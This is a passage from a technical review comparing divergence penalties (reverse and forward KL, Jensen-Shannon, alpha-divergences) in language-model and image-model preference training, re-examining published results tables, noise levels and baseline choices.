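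In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) update the weights during training. A small neural network assigns each token a credit c_t based on the size of its current log-ratio and the entropy of the reference policy's next-token distribution. The credits average 1 within each response, and the margin multiplies each token's β log u_t by its credit. They acknowledge that the normalizers do not cancel and describe the loss as an approximation.

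Both papers used prompts from UltraFeedback for training and automatic preference models to choose the best and worst of five responses. Each table entry gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the win rate on Arena-Hard and the MT-Bench score, in that order.

| Model and preference model | DPO | TGDPO | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 / 30.4 / 8.0 | 43.9 / 34.3 / 8.0 | 47.2 / 42.6 / 7.4 |
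| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 36.2 / 8.2 | 42.5 / 40.5 / 7.9 | 50.6 / 43.3 / 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 23.2 / 7.9 | 35.8 / 25.4 / 8.1 | 34.2 / 28.8 / 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 26.4 / 8.0 | 43.0 / 30.7 / 8.1 | 44.4 / 29.6 / 7.9 |

TGDPO beats DPO on both win rates in every row. Zhu and colleagues report that training until the loss converged cut DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 41.7% to 30.7%, while TGDPO scored 43.9% at convergence. The published formula does not easily explain this gap. With their settings of β = 0.01 for the token rewards and α = 0.5, a token that DPO made e times as likely gets a weight of 1.005, and a 10-nat change gives only 1.05. If the code follows the formula, most of the loss is nearly identical to DPO's.

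Se-DPO has the largest win-rate gains on Llama-3-8B, but its MT-Bench scores there are lower than the model's score of 7.9 before training. The DPO and TGDPO results match those of Zhu and colleagues to the last digit, which suggests that Zhao and colleagues copied them instead of rerunning the baselines. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Arena-Hard win rates were 22.1, 28.8, 22.8 and 25.2% for warm-up periods of 0, 4, 20 and 50%. The lack of a clear trend suggests that differences of a few points may be noise.

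The credit also works against its stated purpose. Zhao and colleagues define it as c_t = β/β_t, so a high credit should mean a weak penalty β_t. Their derivation gives each token an implied reward of β_t log u_t, which equals (β/c_t) log u_t, but the loss uses c_t β log u_t. A high credit therefore strengthens the penalty at the optimum. It also strengthens the token's gradient, so the effect on drift depends on how long training continues.

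### Per-token penalties outside the KL family

TDPO, TGDPO and Se-DPO all start from a per-token reverse KL penalty. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use a Bregman divergence with a token-level Bradley-Terry model, but only to fit the preferences. They report better quality and diversity than existing token-level methods. *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* uses step-wise losses based on Jensen-Shannon and total variation, but to train a student model to match a teacher, so its experiments don't show how such divergences behave as penalties in preference training.

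A token-level version of f-DPO is mathematically possible. Applying the stationarity condition at every prefix, and including the trained policy's later choices in each prefix's value, gives

r(y) = constant + β Σ_t [ f′(u_t) − c_t ], with c_t = E_(z∼π_ref(·|y_<t))[ u f′(u) − f(u) ],

where u inside the average is the ratio for next token z and c_t is now a correction, not a credit. The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two responses. For reverse KL, c_t = 1 and the formula reduces to DPO. For Jensen-Shannon, c_t is the reference policy's average of log((1 + u)/2). A program can compute it from the two models' softmax outputs, so no unknown normalizers remain.

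Such a loss would treat a large change on one token differently from the same total change spread over many tokens. Leaving aside the corrections c_t, a 10-nat rise in one token's log-probability adds at most 0.69β to the implied reward under Jensen-Shannon, while the same rise spread over 200 tokens adds 4.9β. A policy would thus need little extra reward to justify a large jump on one token. Forward KL has the same weakness for rises but penalizes large falls heavily. A 10-nat fall on one token changes the implied reward by about −22,000β, compared with −10β when the fall is spread evenly over 200 tokens. Forward KL would therefore be a natural choice for keeping the probability of the end-of-sequence token from collapsing.

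## Experiments toward an explicit target distribution

f-DPG makes it possible to fix the target distribution and change only the divergence that fits the policy to it. Go and colleagues ran this comparison with forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and total variation. Because the target stays the same, any difference between the trained policies comes from the fitting, through either different optima or noisier gradients.

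### Thirteen tasks

Most runs start from the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and produce texts of at most 40 tokens. The thirteen tasks are:

- one sentiment task with a reward target;
- eight required-word tasks, made up of four words with a binary and a reward target each;
- two tasks that balance how texts treat gender and religion;
- two tasks with prompts, in which T5-small summarizes news articles and the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo completes Python functions.

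For each run they tracked up to eight measures: the four divergences from the target, the reverse KL from the original model, an alignment score (how far the texts show the desired feature), the entropy, and the standard deviation of the pseudo-rewards. They tuned the training settings only for forward KL, the established method, and reused them for the other divergences. This favours forward KL, which makes its poor results more convincing.

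### Sentiment

The reward is log φ, where φ is a classifier's probability that the text is positive, and β is 0.1. The target is therefore proportional to π_ref · φ¹⁰. If two texts are equally likely under the reference policy and have φ values of 0.5 and 1, the first has about a thousandth of the second's weight.

The reverse KL variant reached the highest alignment score and by far the lowest reverse KL divergence from the target. But it did not reduce the other three divergences, moved far from the reference policy and lost entropy. The other variants reduced all four divergences, and Jensen-Shannon did best overall.

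The table adds measures of text quality for this task and for the required words. Self-BLEU-5 measures how much wording the samples share, so a higher value means less variety. Perplexity, computed with a separate small model, is lower for more fluent text.

| Fitting divergence | Sentiment: Self-BLEU-5 | Sentiment: perplexity | Words: texts with the word | Words: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
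| Forward KL | 0.62 | 58.9 | 45% | 90.6 |
| Total variation | 0.65 | 59.5 | 60% | 80.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.64 | 59.7 | 66% | 79.5 |
| Reverse KL | 0.70 | 53.2 | 60% | 79.5 |

On sentiment, reverse KL produced more fluent but more repetitive text, which suggests it captured only part of the target. The Self-BLEU gap is large compared with the reported spread of 0.01, but the entropy gap (151 versus about 158) is smaller than the spread of 8 to 10.

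The example texts suggest that Jensen-Shannon had not reached the target either. Three of its six examples score below 0.1, while all six reverse KL examples score 1.00. Six texts are too few to estimate a rate, but the target would almost never produce a text with such a low score. The difference comes from the pseudo-rewards. At φ = 0.01, the reverse KL pseudo-reward is about −46 when the policy is near the reference, whereas the Jensen-Shannon pseudo-reward cannot fall below −0.69.

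### Required words

Each of the four words appears in between 8 in a million and 1 in 1,000 of the original model's texts. Every variant moved the policy closer to the target distribution, but the forward KL variant did worst, even when closeness was measured by forward KL.

By the same calculation as before, the four words should appear in 65% of texts on average under the reward target at β = 0.1. The table's averages presumably come from this target, because reverse KL cannot fit the binary one. If so, Jensen-Shannon matched the target average at 66%, and forward KL fell 20 points short at 45%. The reported spreads of 9 to 20 points are too wide to rank the other three variants.

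When Go and colleagues plot alignment against entropy across tasks, forward KL has low alignment and high diversity, reverse KL has the opposite, and Jensen-Shannon is always among the best trade-offs. Forward KL's shortfall could explain its high diversity, because a policy that has moved only part of the way from a varied reference policy will look diverse and poorly aligned. The plot therefore cannot show that forward KL covers the target better.

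### Gender, religion, summaries and code

For gender, the target requires that half the generated biographies contain more female than male pronouns and that all contain a word related to science. Reverse KL gave the best results, especially on the science requirement, though apparently with lower entropy. Forward KL again did worst.

The religion task uses a classifier that scores how favourably a text portrays a group. Texts from prompts about Muslims started at an average of 0.385, and the target was 0.568, the score for Christians. Training moved the ratio of the Christian score to the Muslim score from 1:0.677 to 1:0.801 on average. If the score for Christians is held at 0.568, this closes a little under 40% of the gap. Total variation converged poorly because the original model was already close to the target, and total variation's updates are noisy there.

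For summaries, the binary target accepts a text only if it names at least four people, places or other entities and all of them appear in the article. Jensen-Shannon came closer to the target than forward KL. Training also raised the summaries' overlap with human-written summaries, although it never used those. For code, the target accepts only functions that compile, and Jensen-Shannon again did better than forward KL.

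Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Alignment scores rose steadily with model size, but the divergences kept the same general ranking.

### What the pseudo-rewards explain

Most variants did not do best on the divergence they minimized. Usually one or two variants were best by every measure, which suggests that gradient descent reaches the target more easily for some divergences than for others. Go and colleagues attribute these differences to the pseudo-rewards, whose large spikes under forward KL make its updates sensitive to sampling noise.

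Their main evidence is the standard deviation of the pseudo-rewards, which was high for forward KL on the word tasks. But this measure depends on the scale of each divergence's generator. At the start of training for a required word, the policy equals the reference policy, so p/π takes one value for texts with the word and another for texts without it. Every pseudo-reward then also takes two values, and once the average is subtracted, the updates under different divergences differ only in scale.

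For the binary target and the word that appears in 1 in 1,000 texts, the initial standard deviation is 32 under forward KL and 0.22 under Jensen-Shannon, but the two updates have the same relative noise. The optimizer, Adam, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so the difference in scale mostly disappears.

The divergences behave differently only once the policy has raised the probability of some texts containing the word more than others. After that, a few texts whose probability has risen too little can dominate a forward KL update.

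Their ablations, all on the word "amazing", test this account more directly:

- Raising the batch size to 2,048 texts reduced forward KL's variance, but forward KL still trailed the other divergences. Either that batch is still too small or noise is only part of the problem.
- Subtracting a baseline improved every variant, and reverse KL most, because its pseudo-rewards include large negative values.
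- Replacing the estimated normalizing constant with the true one made no significant difference, so errors in Z do not explain the ranking.

### A target the policy can represent

To remove the effect of limited capacity, Go and colleagues started from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews and used the original GPT-2 as the target. Both models have the same architecture, so the policy can match the target exactly.

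Over three seeds, the runs minimizing total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence approached the target quickly and steadily. The runs minimizing forward KL lagged far behind and moved away from the target as measured by total variation. Different optima cannot explain this lag, so it must come from the optimization, most likely from the high variance of the pseudo-reward.

The policy trained with reverse KL lost much of its entropy early in training but then recovered and converged to the target. The low diversity of reverse KL on the sentiment task could therefore come from a model family that cannot represent the target, or from training that stopped too early. The sentiment runs lasted 1,000 epochs and this run lasted 8,000, although the sentiment batches were about eight times as large.

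The choice between the two KL divergences should hardly matter near the target. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* proves that their gradients agree to first order there if both use the same data-generating process. The result requires every probability ratio to be close to 1. A small average KL does not guarantee this, because large relative errors on unlikely tokens add little to the average. On the sentiment task, texts with very low scores violate this condition by many orders of magnitude.

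### Limits of the design

The experiments isolate the fitting divergence, so they do not show what happens when the penalty changes.

The models are small and old, and the texts are short. Length matters for forward KL because its weight, p/π, is a product over tokens. If each token's log-ratio log(p/π) varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of p/π for the whole text is about 0.5 at 40 tokens and about 22,000 at 1,000 tokens. These experiments may therefore understate the noise that forward KL would cause on long answers.

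The targets also rest on simple tests that do not always capture what people want. One summary passes the entity check even though it describes the boxer Floyd Mayweather as fighting "for" Manny Pacquiao, his opponent in the article. A model that fits such a target more closely can still reproduce the target's mistakes.

### Forward KL without importance weights

The noise in forward KL comes from estimating it with samples from the policy, which requires the importance weights p/π. Methods that avoid these weights help separate the effect of the divergence from the effect of its estimator.

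*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) trained a T5 model to imitate best-of-N sampling when summarizing news. Its target has nearly the same form as the sentiment target, multiplying a response's reference probability by q^(N−1), where q is the share of reference responses that score no higher than that response. Best-of-N sampling draws directly from this target, so minimizing forward KL amounts to ordinary supervised training on those samples.

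With N = 8, forward KL still reached a lower reward than reverse KL, so importance weights cannot be the whole cause of the gap. An equal mixture of the two, known as the Jeffreys divergence, reduced both KL divergences and raised the reward about as much as reverse KL alone.

The ranking of divergences is less consistent in distillation, where the teacher's next-token probabilities are available, so training can compare the full distributions at each position. *EOPSA* (2026), a method for teaching a model safer behaviour, computed forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon over the 512 most likely tokens and found that forward KL gave the best average of safety and reasoning. *DOPD* (2026), another distillation method that trains on the student's own samples, found Jensen-Shannon ahead of both KL divergences, and notes that some earlier work had found otherwise.

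Reverse KL can also be the source of instability. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares the gradients for a single sampled response in distillation. The forward KL gradient with respect to the student's logits has a fixed bound because it is the difference between two probability vectors. The reverse KL gradient has no such bound because it contains a log-ratio. Two almost identical sampling distributions can therefore give very different average reverse KL updates, although the paper does not claim that reverse KL training is always unstable. Gradient noise depends on how a method estimates a divergence as well as on the divergence itself.

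### Larger models

The closest follow-up is *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with f-DPG. It used α-divergences to fit a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover to a target built from correct answers. Reverse KL cannot fit such a target, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that suitable α-divergences remain finite on it.

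At this size, divergences near reverse KL still gave more reliable single attempts, and those towards forward KL still solved more problems over many attempts. The study covered one base model and one task, and did not include Jensen-Shannon. Sessa and colleagues' runs on Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters used only the Jeffreys mixture, so they do not test the ranking.

Noise made training unstable from the midpoint of the family to the forward KL end unless Kruszewski and colleagues capped the pseudo-reward, which they did at 10. Capping it to control the noise also changes the divergence. For forward KL, every response with π/p below 1/11 gets the same pseudo-reward, which amounts to using a new generator with a constant slope in that range.

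They also leave open whether the differences come from the training path or from the best policy the model family can represent. To test this, they propose starting training near forward KL and moving gradually towards reverse KL. If the final policy is more diverse than one trained near reverse KL throughout, the training path matters.

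## Experiments on preference data

Most preference training starts from pairs of answers and has no explicit target distribution, so experiments compare whole training recipes, in which the penalty, the loss and the data all affect the result. These experiments are also the usual evidence that changing the divergence increases diversity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, presents f-DPO as a way to trade off concentration on a few high-reward responses against coverage of all plausible ones. The measurements show this trade-off for forward KL, but they don't show whether a larger β or a higher sampling temperature would achieve it more easily.

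### Film reviews with GPT-2 Large

Wang and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. They ran f-DPO at β = 0.1 and two PPO baselines, one with the penalty in the reward and one with it in the loss, at β = 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. Although the baselines received the classifier's score directly, f-DPO achieved higher reward than either at the same divergence.

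f-DPO's lead over PPO is most informative for reverse KL. Under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon, PPO with the penalty in the reward makes unlikely responses even less likely when it should make them more likely, so part of f-DPO's advantage under those divergences comes from a faulty baseline.

Policies trained with reverse KL had the lowest entropy, and those trained with forward KL had the highest. Jensen-Shannon fell between the two, and the α-divergences fell between Jensen-Shannon and forward KL.

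### Accuracy and diversity in dialogue

The second test used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and Anthropic's HH dialogues. For each test prompt, Wang and colleagues sampled 25 responses by nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. They measured diversity in three ways:

- Predictive entropy estimates how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible responses.
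- Self-BLEU, as in the f-DPG experiments, is lower when the responses share less wording.
- Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of n-word sequences, so a higher value means more variety.

Accuracy is presumably the share of test pairs in which the policy's implied reward is higher for the preferred answer. The table shows results at temperature 1.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Distinct-2 | Distinct-1 | Self-BLEU | Entropy |
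|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.880 | 12.25 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 0.159 | 0.021 | 0.878 | 12.31 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 0.199 | 0.026 | 0.849 | 12.85 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 0.206 | 0.028 | 0.841 | 12.90 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 0.202 | 0.027 | 0.839 | 12.98 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 0.210 | 0.029 | 0.834 | 13.01 |

Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs. Reverse KL would then have ranked 172 pairs correctly and Jensen-Shannon 171. With 256 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 67% is 2.9 percentage points, so the table does not show which of these two penalties is more accurate or how the three α values rank.

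Reverse KL ranks 33 more pairs correctly than forward KL, which is a real difference. But forward KL's 139 correct pairs are only 11 more than expected from guessing, or 1.4 standard errors. Under every penalty, f′ increases with the density ratio, so the implied reward ranks two answers by their ratios. With accuracy near 50%, training raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's hardly more often than chance would. Forward KL's outputs may therefore be diverse simply because the model learned little from the pairs. Wang and colleagues do not report the model's diversity before preference training, which would show how much each penalty preserved.

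In their study of token-level DPO, Zeng and colleagues found almost the same accuracy as in the table for forward KL on this model and dataset, but their accuracy for DPO was almost eight points lower. This difference between the two teams' DPO results is more than half the table's gap between reverse and forward KL.

### Sampling temperature

Raising the sampling temperature flattens the next-token distribution, so the generated text varies more. Wang and colleagues repeated the diversity tests at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4 and found a broadly similar pattern.

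| Penalty | Distinct-2 at 0.6 | at 1.0 | at 1.4 | Self-BLEU at 0.6 | at 1.0 | at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.062 | 0.151 | 0.657 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.798 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.066 | 0.159 | 0.644 | 0.868 | 0.878 | 0.800 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.206 | 0.669 | 0.858 | 0.841 | 0.760 |
| Forward KL | 0.093 | 0.210 | 0.708 | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.757 |

Forward KL and the α-divergence produce more diverse samples than reverse KL at every temperature. Jensen-Shannon's small advantage over reverse KL is not consistent across temperatures. Its self-BLEU is slightly worse at 0.6 and 1.4, and its distinct-2 is lower at 1.4. Self-BLEU is also noisy. Under reverse KL it rises between temperatures 0.6 and 1.0, although samples should become less alike as temperature increases, so differences of about 0.01 mean little.

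Temperature changes diversity far more than the penalty does. At temperature 1, replacing reverse KL with forward KL raises distinct-2 by a factor of 1.4. Raising the temperature of the reverse KL model from 1.0 to 1.4 raises it by a factor of 4.4. If the increase is smooth, a temperature of about 1.1 would give the reverse KL model the same distinct-2 as the forward KL model at temperature 1, without retraining or loss of ranking accuracy. Sample quality might fall, which the experiment does not measure.

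### GPT-4 as the judge

Accuracy on recorded pairs does not measure the quality of the text a model writes, so Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. GPT-4 preferred the Jensen-Shannon model to both the reverse KL and α-divergence models, and slightly preferred the α-divergence model to the forward KL model.

Reverse KL was more accurate than Jensen-Shannon by only one pair, so the accuracy and GPT-4 results hardly conflict. The GPT-4 result is also weak evidence that the shape of the Jensen-Shannon penalty helps, because at equal β its unscaled generator penalizes small changes half as strongly as reverse KL does. Reverse KL with β = 0.05 might also have won.

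GPT-4 also compared f-DPO with the version of PPO with the penalty in the loss. f-DPO did about as well and in some cases significantly better. The published examples show that these models were limited. In one, the Jensen-Shannon model was asked about the central dogma of molecular biology and kept repeating one sentence about ribosomes. GPT-4 noted the repetition but still chose this answer over PPO's, which it judged less accurate.

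### An independent rerun of f-DPO

Kim and colleagues reran f-DPO as a baseline for their own method, BPO. They used the same base model and dataset as Wang and colleagues, and kept the fine-tuned reference policy, β, learning rate and batch size the same in all runs. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset and with the reference policy's answers.

| Model | Wins against preferred answers | Wins against reference policy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-1 |
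|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33.5% | – | 3.508 | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| DPO (reverse KL) | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.801 | 0.145 | 0.336 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.354 | 0.088 | 0.338 |
| f-DPO, α = 0.1 | 47.5% | 64.0% | 3.125 | 0.123 | 0.332 |
| f-DPO, Jensen-Shannon | 52.0% | 70.0% | 2.723 | 0.139 | 0.299 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | 53.5% | 72.0% | 2.369 | 0.134 | 0.279 |

The entropies are on a different scale from those of Wang and colleagues, so only comparisons within the same table make sense. All the win rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with 200 judgments per comparison. The standard error would then be about 3.5 points for a win rate near 50%.

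The rerun includes the reference policy, which was missing from the earlier table. Against the preferred answers, forward KL scored one point higher than the reference policy, while DPO scored 15 points higher. Forward KL also kept most of the reference policy's entropy. This fits the suspicion that forward KL at this β stays diverse by staying close to the reference policy, although GPT-4 preferred its answers to the reference policy's 55.5% of the time.

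A rough benchmark for this trade-off is a system that answers each prompt with the DPO model 22% of the time and with the reference policy otherwise. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the two entropies, so this system would have an entropy of at least about 3.35, which is the figure for forward KL. Its win rates would be 36.8% against the preferred answers and 54.7% against the reference policy, compared with 34.5% and 55.5% for forward KL. Within the noise, training with forward KL did no better than choosing at random between the two existing models.

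The α-divergence at α = 0.1 did better than this benchmark. The trained model won 47.5% and 64.0% of comparisons, while a mixture with the same entropy, 3.125, would win 41.6% and 61.7%. Kim and colleagues tried α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and reported the value with the best win rate, which biases the comparison in the trained model's favour. Of the four values, 0.1 is also the closest to reverse KL.

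The Jensen-Shannon results do not fit a simple scale from reverse to forward KL. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Jensen-Shannon beat the preferred answers slightly more often than DPO did and had lower entropy, whereas in Wang and colleagues' experiment its entropy was slightly higher than reverse KL's. The unscaled Jensen-Shannon generator amounts to a weaker penalty near the reference, and a weaker reverse KL penalty would plausibly have the effect that Kim and colleagues observed.

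The chi-squared penalty, which is apparently the mixed penalty of Huang and colleagues, had the highest win rates and the lowest entropy of the f-DPO variants. But its win rate was only 5 points higher than DPO's in one comparison and half a point higher in the other. On summarization with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model, it won 46.0% of comparisons against the preferred summaries, while DPO won 47.0%.

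### f-PO's win rates

Experiments with f-PO test the fitting divergence, not the penalty. Han and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the helpful part of HH and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. For each comparison, GPT-4 judged answers to 100 prompts twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time.

Han and colleagues varied α across the family. In the fit, α near 0 approximates EXO and α near 1 approximates DPO. The win rate changed smoothly with α and peaked at α = 0.1. The table compares the resulting model with baselines whose numbers they took from the EXO paper. The first four columns of numbers are for models trained on preference pairs.

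| Method | TL;DR, against reference | TL;DR, against preferred | HH, against reference | HH, against preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.0% | 30.5% | 58.0% | 37.0% |
| EXO | 83.0% | 55.0% | 73.0% | 51.0% |
| f-PO, α = 0.1 | 84.0% | 61.5% | 80.5% | 56.0% |

f-PO beats DPO by 22.5 and 19 points on HH. In the rerun by Kim and colleagues, the same α beat DPO by only 4 and 3.5 points. Most of the difference comes from the DPO baseline. The two papers report similar EXO results, 73.0% and 51.0% against 70.5% and 49.5%, but DPO scores 58.0% and 37.0% in one and 71.5% and 48.5% in the other. The evaluations differ in their prompts, since Kim and colleagues used single-turn dialogues, but that should affect EXO as well. A poorly tuned DPO run is the likelier explanation for the large gap.

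When a reward model supplied the targets, f-PO won 85.0% of comparisons against the reference policy and 63.5% against the preferred answers on HH. Drawing 128 answers from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest reward did about as well, at 86.0% and 63.0%.

Han and colleagues did not measure diversity. Kim and colleagues did, and every f-PO variant they tried had lower entropy on HH than DPO.

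| Method | Wins against preferred answers | Wins against reference policy | Entropy | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.801 | 0.336 |
| f-PO, α = 0.1 | 52.0% | 75.5% | 2.298 | 0.290 |
| f-PO, Jensen-Shannon | 54.5% | 76.0% | 2.531 | 0.283 |
| EXO | 49.5% | 70.5% | 2.321 | 0.268 |
| BPO, KLIEP | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.901 | 0.332 |
| BPO, LSIF | 50.5% | 72.5% | 2.908 | 0.321 |
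| BPO, scaled Basu | 57.0% | 77.0% | 3.010 | 0.340 |

The pairwise loss probably causes f-PO's low entropy. EXO exaggerates majority preferences, and the loss at α = 0.1 does so almost as much, with an effect similar to using a smaller β. On GPT-J summaries, however, f-PO with Jensen-Shannon had higher entropy than DPO (0.302 against 0.276) and also won more often.

### f-PO on larger models

Han and colleagues then trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and compared them with SimPO, the strongest earlier baseline. AlpacaEval 2 corrects its win rate for answer length so that longer answers don't gain an advantage.

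| Model | α | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, f-PO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Arena-Hard, f-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 0.99 | 21.5% | 23.7% | 16.6% | 16.8% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 0.925 | 32.1% | 32.9% | 21.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.99 | 22.0% | 23.5% | 23.4% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 0.99 | 44.7% | 45.3% | 33.8% | 33.5% |

Llama-3-8B Instruct's gain on AlpacaEval 2, from 44.7% to 45.3%, amounts to about five of the 805 prompts. Only the Llama base model's gain on Arena-Hard, 24 of 500 questions, is large enough to stand out.

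It is also unclear how much of any gain comes from the divergence. These runs use SimPO's scores in place of DPO's log ratios, and at α = 0.99 the loss is almost the same as SimPO's. Han and colleagues set β, the target margin and the learning rate separately for each model, and report the best result over a range of α. They take the SimPO numbers from the SimPO paper.

The two teams also disagree about which dataset f-PO used. Kim and colleagues state that it was an older version of the preference dataset, on which SimPO scored 44.7%. Han and colleagues name a dataset labelled with ArmoRM, a reward model. If that is the newer version, f-PO scored well below SimPO's matching 53.7%.

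### BPO's claim to improve both

Kim and colleagues claim that BPO improves both win rate and diversity. In their HH table, every BPO variant had higher entropy than DPO and win rates at least as high. The scaled Basu variant was the only method to beat DPO on all five measures. Its win rate against the preferred answers was 8.5 points higher than DPO's, which is about 1.7 standard errors if the 200 judgments were independent. On GPT-J summaries, its win rate was 61.0% compared with 47.0% for DPO, and its entropy was 0.318 compared with 0.276. The gains are more credible than any single row because they repeatedly go in the same direction.

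An ablation supports the earlier explanation that BPO's gains come from the extra weight it gives confident pairs. With the scaled Basu loss at λ = −½, both measures were close to DPO's. Raising λ improved both up to a point and widened the spread of the implied reward gaps.

The weighting also helped f-DPO. With a forward KL penalty, replacing the logistic fit with the scaled Basu fit raised the win rate against preferred answers from 34.5% to 39.5%, while entropy fell from 3.354 to 3.237. With a Jensen-Shannon penalty, the win rate rose from 52.0% to 55.0% and entropy from 2.723 to 2.856. Changing the fitting loss thus changed entropy by about as much as switching between reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon did.

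On Llama-3-8B Instruct, BPO combined with SimPO's scores reached 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 53.7% for SimPO on the same data. On Mistral-7B, BPO raised DPO's result from 15.1% to 19.1%. Neither test measured diversity, so only the results on the two smaller models support the claim that BPO improves both performance and diversity.

### Text-to-image alignment

Sun, Xia and colleagues, in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization* (2025), applied the f-DPO loss to Stable Diffusion v1-5. Stable Diffusion generates an image by removing noise in steps, so the density ratio compares the probabilities of the whole sequence of steps. They trained with an existing method that assesses preferences at every step, and evaluated one model per divergence on 400 prompts.

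They concluded that Jensen-Shannon gives the best trade-off between alignment and diversity. It had the highest mean on all four measures of human preference, though reverse KL was slightly better at matching the image to the text. The table shows two of the preference measures and two measures of similarity between images. Higher similarity means less diversity.

| Penalty | ImageReward | PickScore | Image-to-image CLIPScore | Structural similarity |
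|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.173 | 20.908 | 0.799 | 0.734 |
| Reverse KL | 0.619 | 21.621 | 0.846 | 0.666 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.622 | 21.569 | 0.839 | 0.673 |
| α = 0.6 | 0.491 | 21.357 | 0.839 | 0.632 |
| Forward KL | 0.551 | 21.552 | 0.844 | 0.657 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.631 | 21.635 | 0.847 | 0.651 |

Jensen-Shannon scores 0.012 higher than reverse KL on ImageReward. The standard deviation across prompts is about 0.94, so with 400 prompts the standard error of each mean is about 0.047, roughly four times the gap. The lead is larger on the aesthetics score, 5.884 against 5.812 with a standard error of 0.026. All the models used the same prompts, so a paired test might detect smaller differences, but Sun and colleagues do not report one.

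The ImageReward scores for the α-divergences also look noisy. They go from 0.619 at reverse KL to 0.561, 0.622, 0.491 and 0.561 at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and then to 0.551 at forward KL. The theory does not predict such jumps between neighbouring penalties, so they probably come from variation between training runs.

The diversity results depend on the measure. Jensen-Shannon has the highest image-to-image CLIPScore of all the penalties, so its images are the least diverse in content. It is more diverse than reverse KL on six of the eight diversity measures, but two of those six are image entropies, which describe the detail within a single image, and it leads on one of these by only 0.0001. The α = 0.6 model is the most diverse on five measures and scores lowest on ImageReward and PickScore, so there is a trade-off between diversity and these scores, though forward KL is not at the diverse,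 low-scoring end of it.

Sun and colleagues attribute Jensen-Shannon's result to a smoother loss surface. Their analysis takes gradients with respect to the density ratios, whereas training changes log-probabilities. Even for reverse KL, the gradient with respect to the density ratio is smaller for the preferred image than for the rejected one, although the gradients with respect to the log-probabilities are equal in size.

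### What a matched comparison would need

The most consistent finding is that forward KL produces more diverse outputs than DPO but follows preferences less well. Wang and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all found this at the β they used. None of them shows that forward KL gives a better tradeoff between diversity and following preferences than DPO with a larger β.

At the same β, forward KL fits a pair after a much smaller fall in the rejected answer's probability than reverse KL does. Forward KL would need a β of about 0.00005 to require the same fall for a 73% win probability as reverse KL does at β = 0.1. Rescaling by f″(1) does not remove this gap, because both generators have f″(1) = 1 and the gap appears only when probabilities change a lot.

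Wang and colleagues trained f-DPO on HH at β = 0.3 and 0.9 for their calibration tests, but they do not report accuracy or diversity for those runs. Plotting accuracy against diversity across values of β would show whether one penalty's curve lies above another's. Varying β matters because the six offline losses in Tang and colleagues' sweep reached similar peak win rates at quite different values of β.

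The models are also small. The largest language model in these studies that was trained with a penalty other than reverse KL and measured for diversity is GPT-J, and that test covered only chi-squared. No published study appears to have compared several penalty divergences for a language model on preference data at matched drift or matched reward.

Work on image generators shows what such a design would look like. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) trains a baseline called RAM at several values of β and compares methods at equal reward. Of the RAM runs, only the one with β = 2 reached a score of 0.96 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts. Its drift, measured by the image-distance metric FID, was 120, and its diversity was 0.174. The paper's own variants reached the same score with less drift (111 to 114) and more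 diversity (0.193 to 0.225), so a badly chosen β for the baseline cannot explain the gain.

*iADD* (2026) measures diversity with the reward held at 0.38, and reward with the diversity held at 1.285. Its baselines include a KL penalty, which reduced exploitation of the reward model but gave a worse trade-off between reward and diversity than the paper's own method. Neither study compares f-divergences.

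## Effects on calibration

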